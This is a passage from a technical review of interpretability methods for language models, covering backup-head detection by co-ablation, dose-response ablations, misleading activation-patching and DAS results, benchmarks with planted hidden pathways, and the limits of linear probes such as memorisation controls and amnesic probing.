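2. With the model otherwise intact, the researcher ablates each of the other 141 heads alone and records how far the logits move.
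3. The researcher ablates all three name movers together and takes the resulting logits as a new baseline.
4. With the name movers still ablated, the researcher ablates each of the 141 heads again and records how far the logits move from the new baseline.
5. Each head's score is the second movement minus the first.

In symbols, for a head $u$ and a removed set $\mathcal{S}$,

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u),$$

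where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model and $\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal{S}}$ is the change once $\mathcal{S}$ is gone. The function $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. The whole procedure takes about six seconds on GPT-2 small.

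Gong and colleagues prove that the second round of deletions can be indispensable. Let $q$ be 1 while the main components work and 0 once a researcher removes them. Let $b$ be a backup and $n$ an irrelevant component, both with activation 1, and let the answer's logit be

$$q + (1-q)\,a_b.$$

When $q=1$, the logit is 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so ablating $b$ has no effect. Ablating $n$ has no effect either, because $n$ isn't in the formula. Both have the same activation, and the logit's derivative with respect to either is zero, so no score based only on ablation effect, activation and derivative can distinguish them. When $q=0$, ablating $b$ lowers the logit from 1 to 0, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

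The proof applies only to backups that do nothing in the intact model, and only to scores that consider each component separately. Real backups are easier to detect. To compare methods, Gong and colleagues used AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking by | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
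| Effect of ablating the head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score tested | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Tendency to be active along with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | Intact | 0.96 |

The paper's main result is the gap between 0.941 and 0.665, and the comparison with the attribution scores, which estimate each head's importance from gradients, is fair. But the methods in the table's last two rows also use only the intact model, and they do about as well as conditional co-ablation. Ranking by joint activity, unlike ranking by attention, does not require knowing what a name mover attends to. Part of joint activity's score comes from depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers alone, joint activity scores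 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation.

A method can also have a high AUC but mediocre top picks when only eight of 141 heads count as correct. Conditional co-ablation's top eight included four of the eight known backups. The other four may still take part in the repair. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held all eight selected heads at their original outputs, so they could not react, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Doing the same to the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and random sets lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

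The method's results also depended on which heads were missing, not just on how much damage the deletion did. The researchers took 5,000 random trios of heads and chose 16 whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. Starting from those trios, the method found the backups no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.40.

Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. Conditional co-ablation's ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

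### The case that nothing switches on

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until a deletion activates them. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that a compensating component always responds to the main component's signal, usually by opposing it, and that deleting the signal only removes this opposition. A single deletion cannot distinguish the two accounts because it compares only two states, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps.

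They asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for between 53% and 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. If a core neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the average of the two and $\Delta = a(x')-a(x)$. The researchers overwrote the activation with

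$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The dose, $\lambda$, controls the neuron's value. At $\lambda=1$ the neuron keeps its ordinary value. At $\lambda=0$ it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at $\lambda=-1$ it takes the value it has for the opposite statement.

Every ordinary ablation also amounts to some dose, but usually not one the researcher chose. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing the activation with the average, 4, is a dose of 0. Zeroing it is a dose of $-2$, well past the value for "false". If the activations are 6 and 4 instead, zeroing is a dose of $-5$.

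At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They did this by giving it the activation it would have on the partner statement and recording how far the logit difference fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is the component's response to the core's signal. A component is called a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative and a relay if it is positive. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, "own" is $-0.39$ and $\gamma$ is $-0.40$. According to the fitted line, this neuron lowers the logit difference by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core carries no information, and it has almost no effect when the core is inverted. A deletion study would record this weakening as compensation.

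Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The lines were fitted at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, but they also predicted the contributions at half doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

The figure of 68 comes from a test of whether a component responds to the core at all, not whether its response is linear. A quadratic curve predicted the responses to half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the response is smooth and roughly linear between $-1$ and 1. Beyond $-1$ it flattens. They also studied a single judgement at a single token, and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components.

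They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object circuit, giving doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Of the ten later heads in the circuit, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Most of the response came from head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, whose slope of $-0.89$ was seven times as steep as the next steepest.

Two studies reached conflicting results on head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear example of a dormant backup, because its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they deleted three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues, who altered two name movers and measured the total effect instead, could not distinguish the head's slope from zero.

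### How much is normalisation?

Ahmad and colleagues also report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the 4.5% is a share of the change in a later component's contribution, while the 30% is a share of a deleted head's direct effect. The interventions also differ. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in a value from another statement, which need not shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting a head usually does. They say that their check, which covered one neuron in each of three models, does not carry over to deletions.

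Gong and colleagues tested deletions. When they held the normalisation factors at their original values, the backups kept 81% of their increase in importance, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling therefore explains only a small part of the increase, at least for these heads. Rescaling also makes irrelevant heads look more important after a deletion, which explains why removing it improved the ranking.

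### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A straight line with a negative slope is not enough to distinguish a dormant backup from constant opposition. In Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup contributes $1-q$. If a researcher gradually lowered $q$ from 1 to 0, that contribution would rise along a straight line, so a backup that does nothing in the intact model is also a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition. Some of the counterweights Ahmad and colleagues measured help in the intact model and help more when the core's signal weakens. One direction in Mistral-7B has an "own" value of 0.30 and a slope of $-0.08$, so it contributes about 0.22 before anyone intervenes. The eight backups in GPT-2 small similarly had a combined direct effect that was already 0.57. Unlike head 10.7, these components are poorly described as already opposing the signal.

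A better experiment would strengthen the name movers as well as weaken them. If a backup responds to their signal all the time, strengthening them should lower its contribution below the usual level. If the backup turns on only when the signal is lost, strengthening them should not change its contribution, and weakening them should have little effect on it until the signal falls below some threshold. The researcher would have to vary all three name movers together, hold the normalisation factors fixed, and keep the increased values within the range the heads reach on other prompts.

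The results would also need to be plotted separately for each backup and each prompt. Gong and colleagues did weaken the name movers in four equal steps, and the average damage from then deleting a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This pattern could reflect a continuous response, or it could result from averaging abrupt switches that have a different threshold for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues' lines also run through averages.

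Neither team strengthened the signal. Rushing and Nanda did something similar with a head in GPT-2 medium, by adding copies of the head's own output to its input. The more they added, the less the head contributed, as expected if the response is continuous. However, the head was responding to its own output, not to the loss of another head.

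## Activation swaps that give the right output by the wrong route

Deleting a component's activation can put the component in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Activation patching avoids this problem when it replaces the whole activation, because the new value comes from a real prompt. Replacing only part of the activation can still put the component in a state it never reaches.

### Swapping part of an activation

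Researchers swap parts because a whole component is often too coarse a unit. Many of them think that models store features as directions or small subspaces of a component's activations, and that these need not line up with single neurons. To test one direction, they take the target activation $a_t$, the source activation $a_s$ from another prompt, and a vector $v$ of length one, and compute

$$\hat a = a_t + (v^\top a_s - v^\top a_t)\,v.$$

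The resulting activation $\hat a$ matches the source along $v$ and the target in all directions perpendicular to $v$. For a subspace of several dimensions, the columns of a matrix $V$ replace $v$, and $\hat a = a_t + VV^\top(a_s - a_t)$.

There are infinitely many directions to try, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a way to learn one, distributed alignment search (DAS). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, set out the procedure:

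1. The researcher writes down a simple program that might describe what the model does, with a variable such as "the repeated name comes first".
2. For each pair of prompts, the program gives the answer $c$ that the model should produce if this variable had its value from the source and everything else stayed the same.
3. The researcher swaps activations along a trial direction and lets the model finish its calculation.
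4. Gradient descent adjusts the direction to make $c$ more likely, which means minimizing $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \log p(c_k \mid x_k, \hat a_k)$ over $N$ pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. On new pairs, the researcher counts how often the swap produces the predicted answer. This share is the interchange accuracy.

Grant and colleagues consider only linear maps between activations and variables. A later section covers a proof for maps without this restriction. But even a linear search tests only the final answer, not how the altered activation produced it.

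### A flip through an unused coordinate

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how an activation swap can mislead. In a simplified version of its example, a component's activation has two coordinates. The first encodes the feature as −1 or 1, but later parts of the model don't use it. They use only the second, which is 0 on every ordinary input, so the component contributes nothing to the output.

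Suppose a researcher patches the target $(-1, 0)$ from the source $(1, 0)$ along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The source's projection on $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$ and the target's is $-1/\sqrt2$, a difference of $\sqrt2$. The patched activation is therefore

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The swap gives the second coordinate a value that no input gives it, and this changes the output. The effect comes entirely through the second coordinate, even though the two prompts differ only in the first.

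In the full example, a third coordinate carries the real signal. The network turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. With $x=-1$, the diagonal patch gives $(0, 1, -1)$ and an output of $2 - 1 = 1$, as if the input had been 1. Patching the third coordinate gives the same output, so the two patches look equally good. But swapping the first two coordinates completely gives $(1, 0, -1)$, and the output stays at −1. The researcher should be suspicious when swapping part of a component changes the output but swapping all of it does not.

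### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the indirect-object circuit. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and this signal guides where the name movers attend. They used DAS to find a direction for the signal in two places between these groups of heads: the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after layer 8. They tested the learned directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that they had not used in training.

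The main measure is the share of the logit difference that a swap removes. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit, which is the aim of the swap.

| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
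| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP block's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the block's output. An MLP direction can therefore have an ignored part, which lies in those dimensions. The learned MLP direction was a nearly even mix of an ignored part and an effective one. Makelov and colleagues prove that an even mix gives the strongest effect of this kind. The effect is proportional to $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the mixture and its ignored part, and is largest at 45 degrees. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the effect. Swapping all the neuron activations made the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

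The residual-stream direction did much better. Its effect hardly depended on directions that the name movers ignore, and it was close to the direction their attention is most sensitive to (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random vectors). The S-inhibition heads also write to it. DAS therefore found a well-supported direction in the residual stream and a doubtful one nearby, and a researcher who checked only the effect on the output could have reported both.

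In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for a substitute MLP block and learned a direction in its neurons. They then swapped activations along that direction and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than swapping along the direction in the trained block did. The effect seems to depend on where the block sits in the network, not on what the block learned.

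They expect similar directions in any MLP block between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. The feature is present in the block's input, so the neurons' activations reflect it whether or not the block uses it. Some combination of neurons can also write to the direction that the later component reads, because the output matrix can produce any residual-stream vector. DAS only has to add the two directions together. They acknowledge that this argument is informal, and it does not measure how often the problem occurs.

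### Changing a fact without finding it

The same thing happened with factual recall. For each of 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction in the MLP neurons at the last token of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". Swapping along this direction often made the model give the other fact's answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and swapping all the neurons had almost no effect on the logit difference between the two answers.

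This also bears on methods for editing facts, such as ROME, which changes a fact by adding a product of two vectors, $ab^\top$, to an MLP block's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch along a single direction, there is an edit of this form with the same effect at the patched token. They also approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with interventions on one direction of the neurons' activations. When they removed the part of that direction that the output matrix ignores, the interventions achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

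An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, as Peter Hase and colleagues had already observed. This is an objection to treating a successful edit as evidence of where the fact was stored, but not to ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had helped develop. They repeated the name-order experiment and got similar results, with an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP neurons, but they disagree with how Makelov et al. interpret those results.

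They reject the word "illusion" because the same calculation has another reading. In the three-coordinate network, the output can also be written as

$$2h_2 + h_3 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3,$$

which on ordinary inputs is $x - x + x$. On this reading nothing was unused. The network carries the feature along two directions whose effects cancel, and the diagonal patch changes only one of them. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the network that a good method ought to be able to find.

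Makelov and colleagues discussed this reading in 2023, and they concede that in the toy network the choice between the two is artificial. For GPT-2, they give reasons to prefer their own reading. Strong features that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common. Their argument also applies to every MLP block between the two groups of heads, and it would be surprising if all of those blocks took part in the task. The random-weight experiment seems to me the most persuasive reason, since training cannot have produced a meaningful pair of cancelling features in an untrained block. Still, their answer assumes that MLP blocks and attention heads are the right units. If researchers may mix the activations of these units freely, it becomes much harder to distinguish used directions from unused ones.

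Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the part of a direction that the output layer ignores can make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, the third coordinate, $(0,0,1)$, carries the real signal, and the output layer reads only the part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With a target input of 1 and a source input of 5, they patch along this shorter vector and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length one. After rescaling, the patched activation is $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say that rescaling would make the loss larger.

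Even in the corrected example, the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network this small. The doubtful diagonal direction also gives the full 5, because the output is a single number and the readable part of every direction lies along the same line. Wu and colleagues are also right that a faithful direction may have an ignored part, since ordinary activations vary in directions that later layers don't read. But the MLP direction in GPT-2 is doubtful because of how much of its effect depended on that part.

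Another objection is that the effect is small. Wu and colleagues treat an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, and note that they routinely see much higher figures in other work, around 85% in one case. They also say that the logit-difference measure can exaggerate an effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, about half the logit difference is gone but the answer is the same. The effect is larger in the name-order case, where losing 46.7% of the logit difference on a prompt with the average value of 3.5 reduces the odds in favour of the correct name from 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the signal, so nobody should expect one component to flip the answer alone. Even so, a careful user of DAS would probably not have reported a direction with 4% accuracy as the place where the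 model stores name order.

The fact-recall experiment is more open to criticism because Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, and would probably not work on other facts. The name-order directions do not have this problem because they were tested on new sentences. In the conference version, which Geiger co-wrote, Makelov and colleagues keep the word "illusion" but say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

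### Activations that no prompt produces

In the two-coordinate example, the patch succeeded by producing an activation, $(0,1)$, that never occurs on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues (including Christopher Potts, who co-authored the reply) asked how common such off-distribution activations are.

They first show that swaps can produce them even when both activations are ordinary. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take the source $c + (r, 0)$ and the target $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge. Putting the source's first coordinate into the target gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

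$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt2,$$

about 41% beyond the edge. Something similar happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The argument guarantees only that some swaps leave the region, and swaps between points near the centre stay inside it.

Grant and colleagues then measured three kinds of real intervention. The first, mean-difference patching, shifts an activation by the difference between two groups' averages. The second replaces activations with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates them with a few learned directions. The third is a version of DAS that also learns how large the subspace should be. In all three, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone does not make the conclusions of studies that use these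 interventions wrong.

A departure is harmless if later computation ignores it. For example, if the next weight matrix $W$ maps a change $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v) = Wh$. Similarly, if a later step depends only on a number's sign, changing that number from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the step. A departure is harmful, or "pernicious" in their term, if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use, or if it changes behaviour in ways that the tested prompts don't reveal.

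Whether a departure from natural activations is harmful also depends on what the researcher is claiming. The diagonal patch is good evidence that a researcher can control the output through that direction, but poor evidence that the model ordinarily computes its output that way. I think much of the disagreement between Makelov and Wu comes from this difference. As a partial remedy for departures, Grant and colleagues added a training term that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the term reduced departures without lowering accuracy. But it reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues left open how to distinguish the two.

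### Planting a wrong route

To compare methods for telling right routes from wrong ones, researchers need cases where they know the route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four trained language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen carried out 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

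Each planted unit reads the input $\tilde x$ of a later MLP block along a direction $u$ and computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde x - b),$$

with $b$ set slightly above the largest value of $u^\top \tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly 0 on all of those prompts, and the model's answers to them don't change. An intervention that pushes the later state far enough in the right direction switches the unit on.

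Liu and Chen tested four versions of the planted units, which acted through different neurons: new units of their own, one existing neuron, 64 existing neurons, or 128 existing neurons that each stay within their normal range. In the last version, no single neuron looks unusual; only the combination does. After each intervention that gave the intended answer, they switched the planted units off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the planted units, which was the wrong route.

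Checking how far the altered activation lies from natural ones at the place of the intervention did not catch such cases. Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUC for ranking wrong-route successes above genuine ones. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Wrong-route successes tended to look more natural than genuine ones, perhaps because a small push was enough to trigger a planted unit, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger one.

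Liu and Chen's own test looks downstream. They rerun the intervention while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and record how much of the decision disappears:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(d)\,(d - d_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |d|},$$

where $d$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $d_{\text{held}}$ the value with the neurons held in range. If an intervention gives a difference of 4, holding the neurons reduces it to 1, and a typical prompt has a difference of 3, the score is 1. In another version, they first move each layer's activations towards similar natural ones, which can also undo unusual combinations.

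| AUC across models and tasks | Single neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural activations, then holding | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because holding a new planted unit in its natural range means setting it to 0, which is nearly what Liu and Chen did to define a wrong-route success. They treat that column as a sanity check and the last column as the real test. In the last column, the version that uses similar natural activations scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but close to chance on the pronoun task in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48).

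The benchmark also shows that DAS can rely heavily on a shortcut. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, those pathways supplied most of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share ranged from under 1% in one GPT-2 setting to 76% in one Qwen setting. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from using the main directions of variation and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the model's own mechanism if an easier route exists.

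In GPT-2, at least 98.5% of the successes of ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) on the pronoun task came through the planted pathways. Adding a penalty on unnatural downstream activity cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely through the planted pathways.

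Planted pathways don't show how often training produces similar ones, so Liu and Chen applied the test to the unmodified models. They flagged successes with a score above 1, meaning that holding the neurons in range removed more than a typical prompt's whole margin. For ordinary patching and DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen. Even a search barred from the single largest direction of variation produced no flagged cases among 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B. In Qwen, however, they flagged 49 of the same search's 154 successes on the verb task, about 32%, and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task, about 14%, all of them at the final token.

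The Qwen cases are only candidates. In them, the intervention pushed ordinarily active neurons outside their usual range, and nobody knows the true mechanism. Holding neurons in range can also trigger self-repair in later components, which would distort the score.

The low rates elsewhere are also limited evidence, because the test can miss wrong-route successes. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of them when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unusual. The test also ignores pathways through attention heads. Finally, Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended running such searches, so the low rates don't show how often DAS goes wrong inside MLP blocks.

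## Probes that decode information the network may not use

Ablation and patching change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Probing changes nothing. A researcher only trains a probe to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations recorded on labelled inputs. A linear probe computes

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top a + b)}},$$

where $a$ is the activation, $w$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ is a constant, the bias. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p(a)$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The network's own weights stay fixed.

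The researcher then tests the probe on statements kept out of training, usually measuring accuracy and AUC. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones.

A probe's high score can still lead to a false conclusion. The probe may have fitted noise, learned a property that only correlates with the labeled one, or decoded information that the network stores but never uses.

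### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the count for classifiers with a bias. In $n$ dimensions, $m$ points have $2^m$ possible labellings, and a linear classifier can reproduce at most

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

of them. It reaches this maximum when the points are in general position, which means no three on a line, no four on a plane and so on.

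In a plane, $n=2$, and a straight line can separate three points under all 8 possible labelings. For the four corners of a square, a line can separate $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 labelings, all except the two where opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. For six points, a line can separate 32 of the 64 labelings, exactly half.

A language model's activations often have 4,096 dimensions. The number of labellings a linear probe can fit is twice a sum of binomial coefficients. With 4,097 points, the sum includes every coefficient and comes to $2^{4096}$, so the probe can fit all $2^{4097}$ labellings. With 8,194 points, the sum includes half the coefficients, so the probe can fit half the labellings. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives the same point at which a probe can fit half the labellings for any number of dimensions.

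Truth probes often fall well inside this range. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 statements for most of the kinds of truth they studied in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, and their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, has 8,192-dimensional activations. Even if they had labelled the statements by coin toss, a linear probe could probably have classified every training statement correctly.

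The count is an upper limit on what a probe can do. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are possible when points are not in general position. The activations that Ying and colleagues studied varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions, and a probe trained with a penalty on large weights cannot make much use of tiny variations along the other directions.

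Testing a probe on held-out data shows whether it has only fitted noise. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss should score about 50% on new statements, however well it did in training. This check becomes less reliable if the researcher tries many probes, such as one per layer, on the same held-out data and reports the best. With 400 test statements, the accuracy of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the best of 80 independent ones would typically reach about 56%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on separate validation data.

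### Memorising words

Held-out sentences mostly contain words that also occurred in training, so a probe can score well on them by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much room this leaves. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen tag that never changes with context. A probe can only learn these tags word by word. They defined

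$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe identifies parts of speech no more accurately than the linear one but is much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity. In a probe with two hidden layers, it reduced selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

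Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer's activations make it easier to identify the word.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorising, whereas real tagging requires context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that selectivity ranked its probes wrongly. Its new probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the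 paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the word determines its random tag and activations usually encode the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorises the labels increases the total. According to the paper, the probe then doesn't need to be tuned for selectivity.

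A good control task tests for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use in a given experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might predict success only by detecting position. As a control, the paper shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

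### Encoded but not needed

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a particular property could not help. They then looked for that property with a probe. In one version, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish one answer from another.

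The probe recovered tense anyway. For one type of network it was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8% respectively, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

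The filter relied on automatic tense labels that agreed with the standard ones only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses probably remained. A synthetic version avoids this problem. Networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. It was harder to detect in smaller networks, which suggests that networks keep information they don't need partly because they have spare capacity.

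Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure to find a property can be more informative than its success. If a good probe can't find the property, the network probably isn't using it at that point. This inference still depends on the type of probe, since a linear one can miss information that the network stores along a curve.

### Deleting what the probe found

A causal test of whether the network uses the information is to remove it and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this for BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words.

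1. Train a linear probe for the property on BERT's last-layer activations.
2. Delete the direction the probe found. For a direction $w$ of length one, this means replacing $a$ with $a - (w^\top a)\,w$. A property with more than two values takes several directions.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat, until a probe can barely do better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the reduced activations to the layer that predicts words, and compare its accuracy with the accuracy after deleting equally many random directions.

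With nothing deleted, and the words visible to the model, BERT named the right word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (subject, object...) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
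| Type of name (person, place...) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe decodes a property and how important that property is for predicting words, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. The probe easily decoded where phrases start, but deleting that information did not harm word prediction. Detailed part of speech was about as easy to decode, and deleting it did far more damage than deleting random directions.

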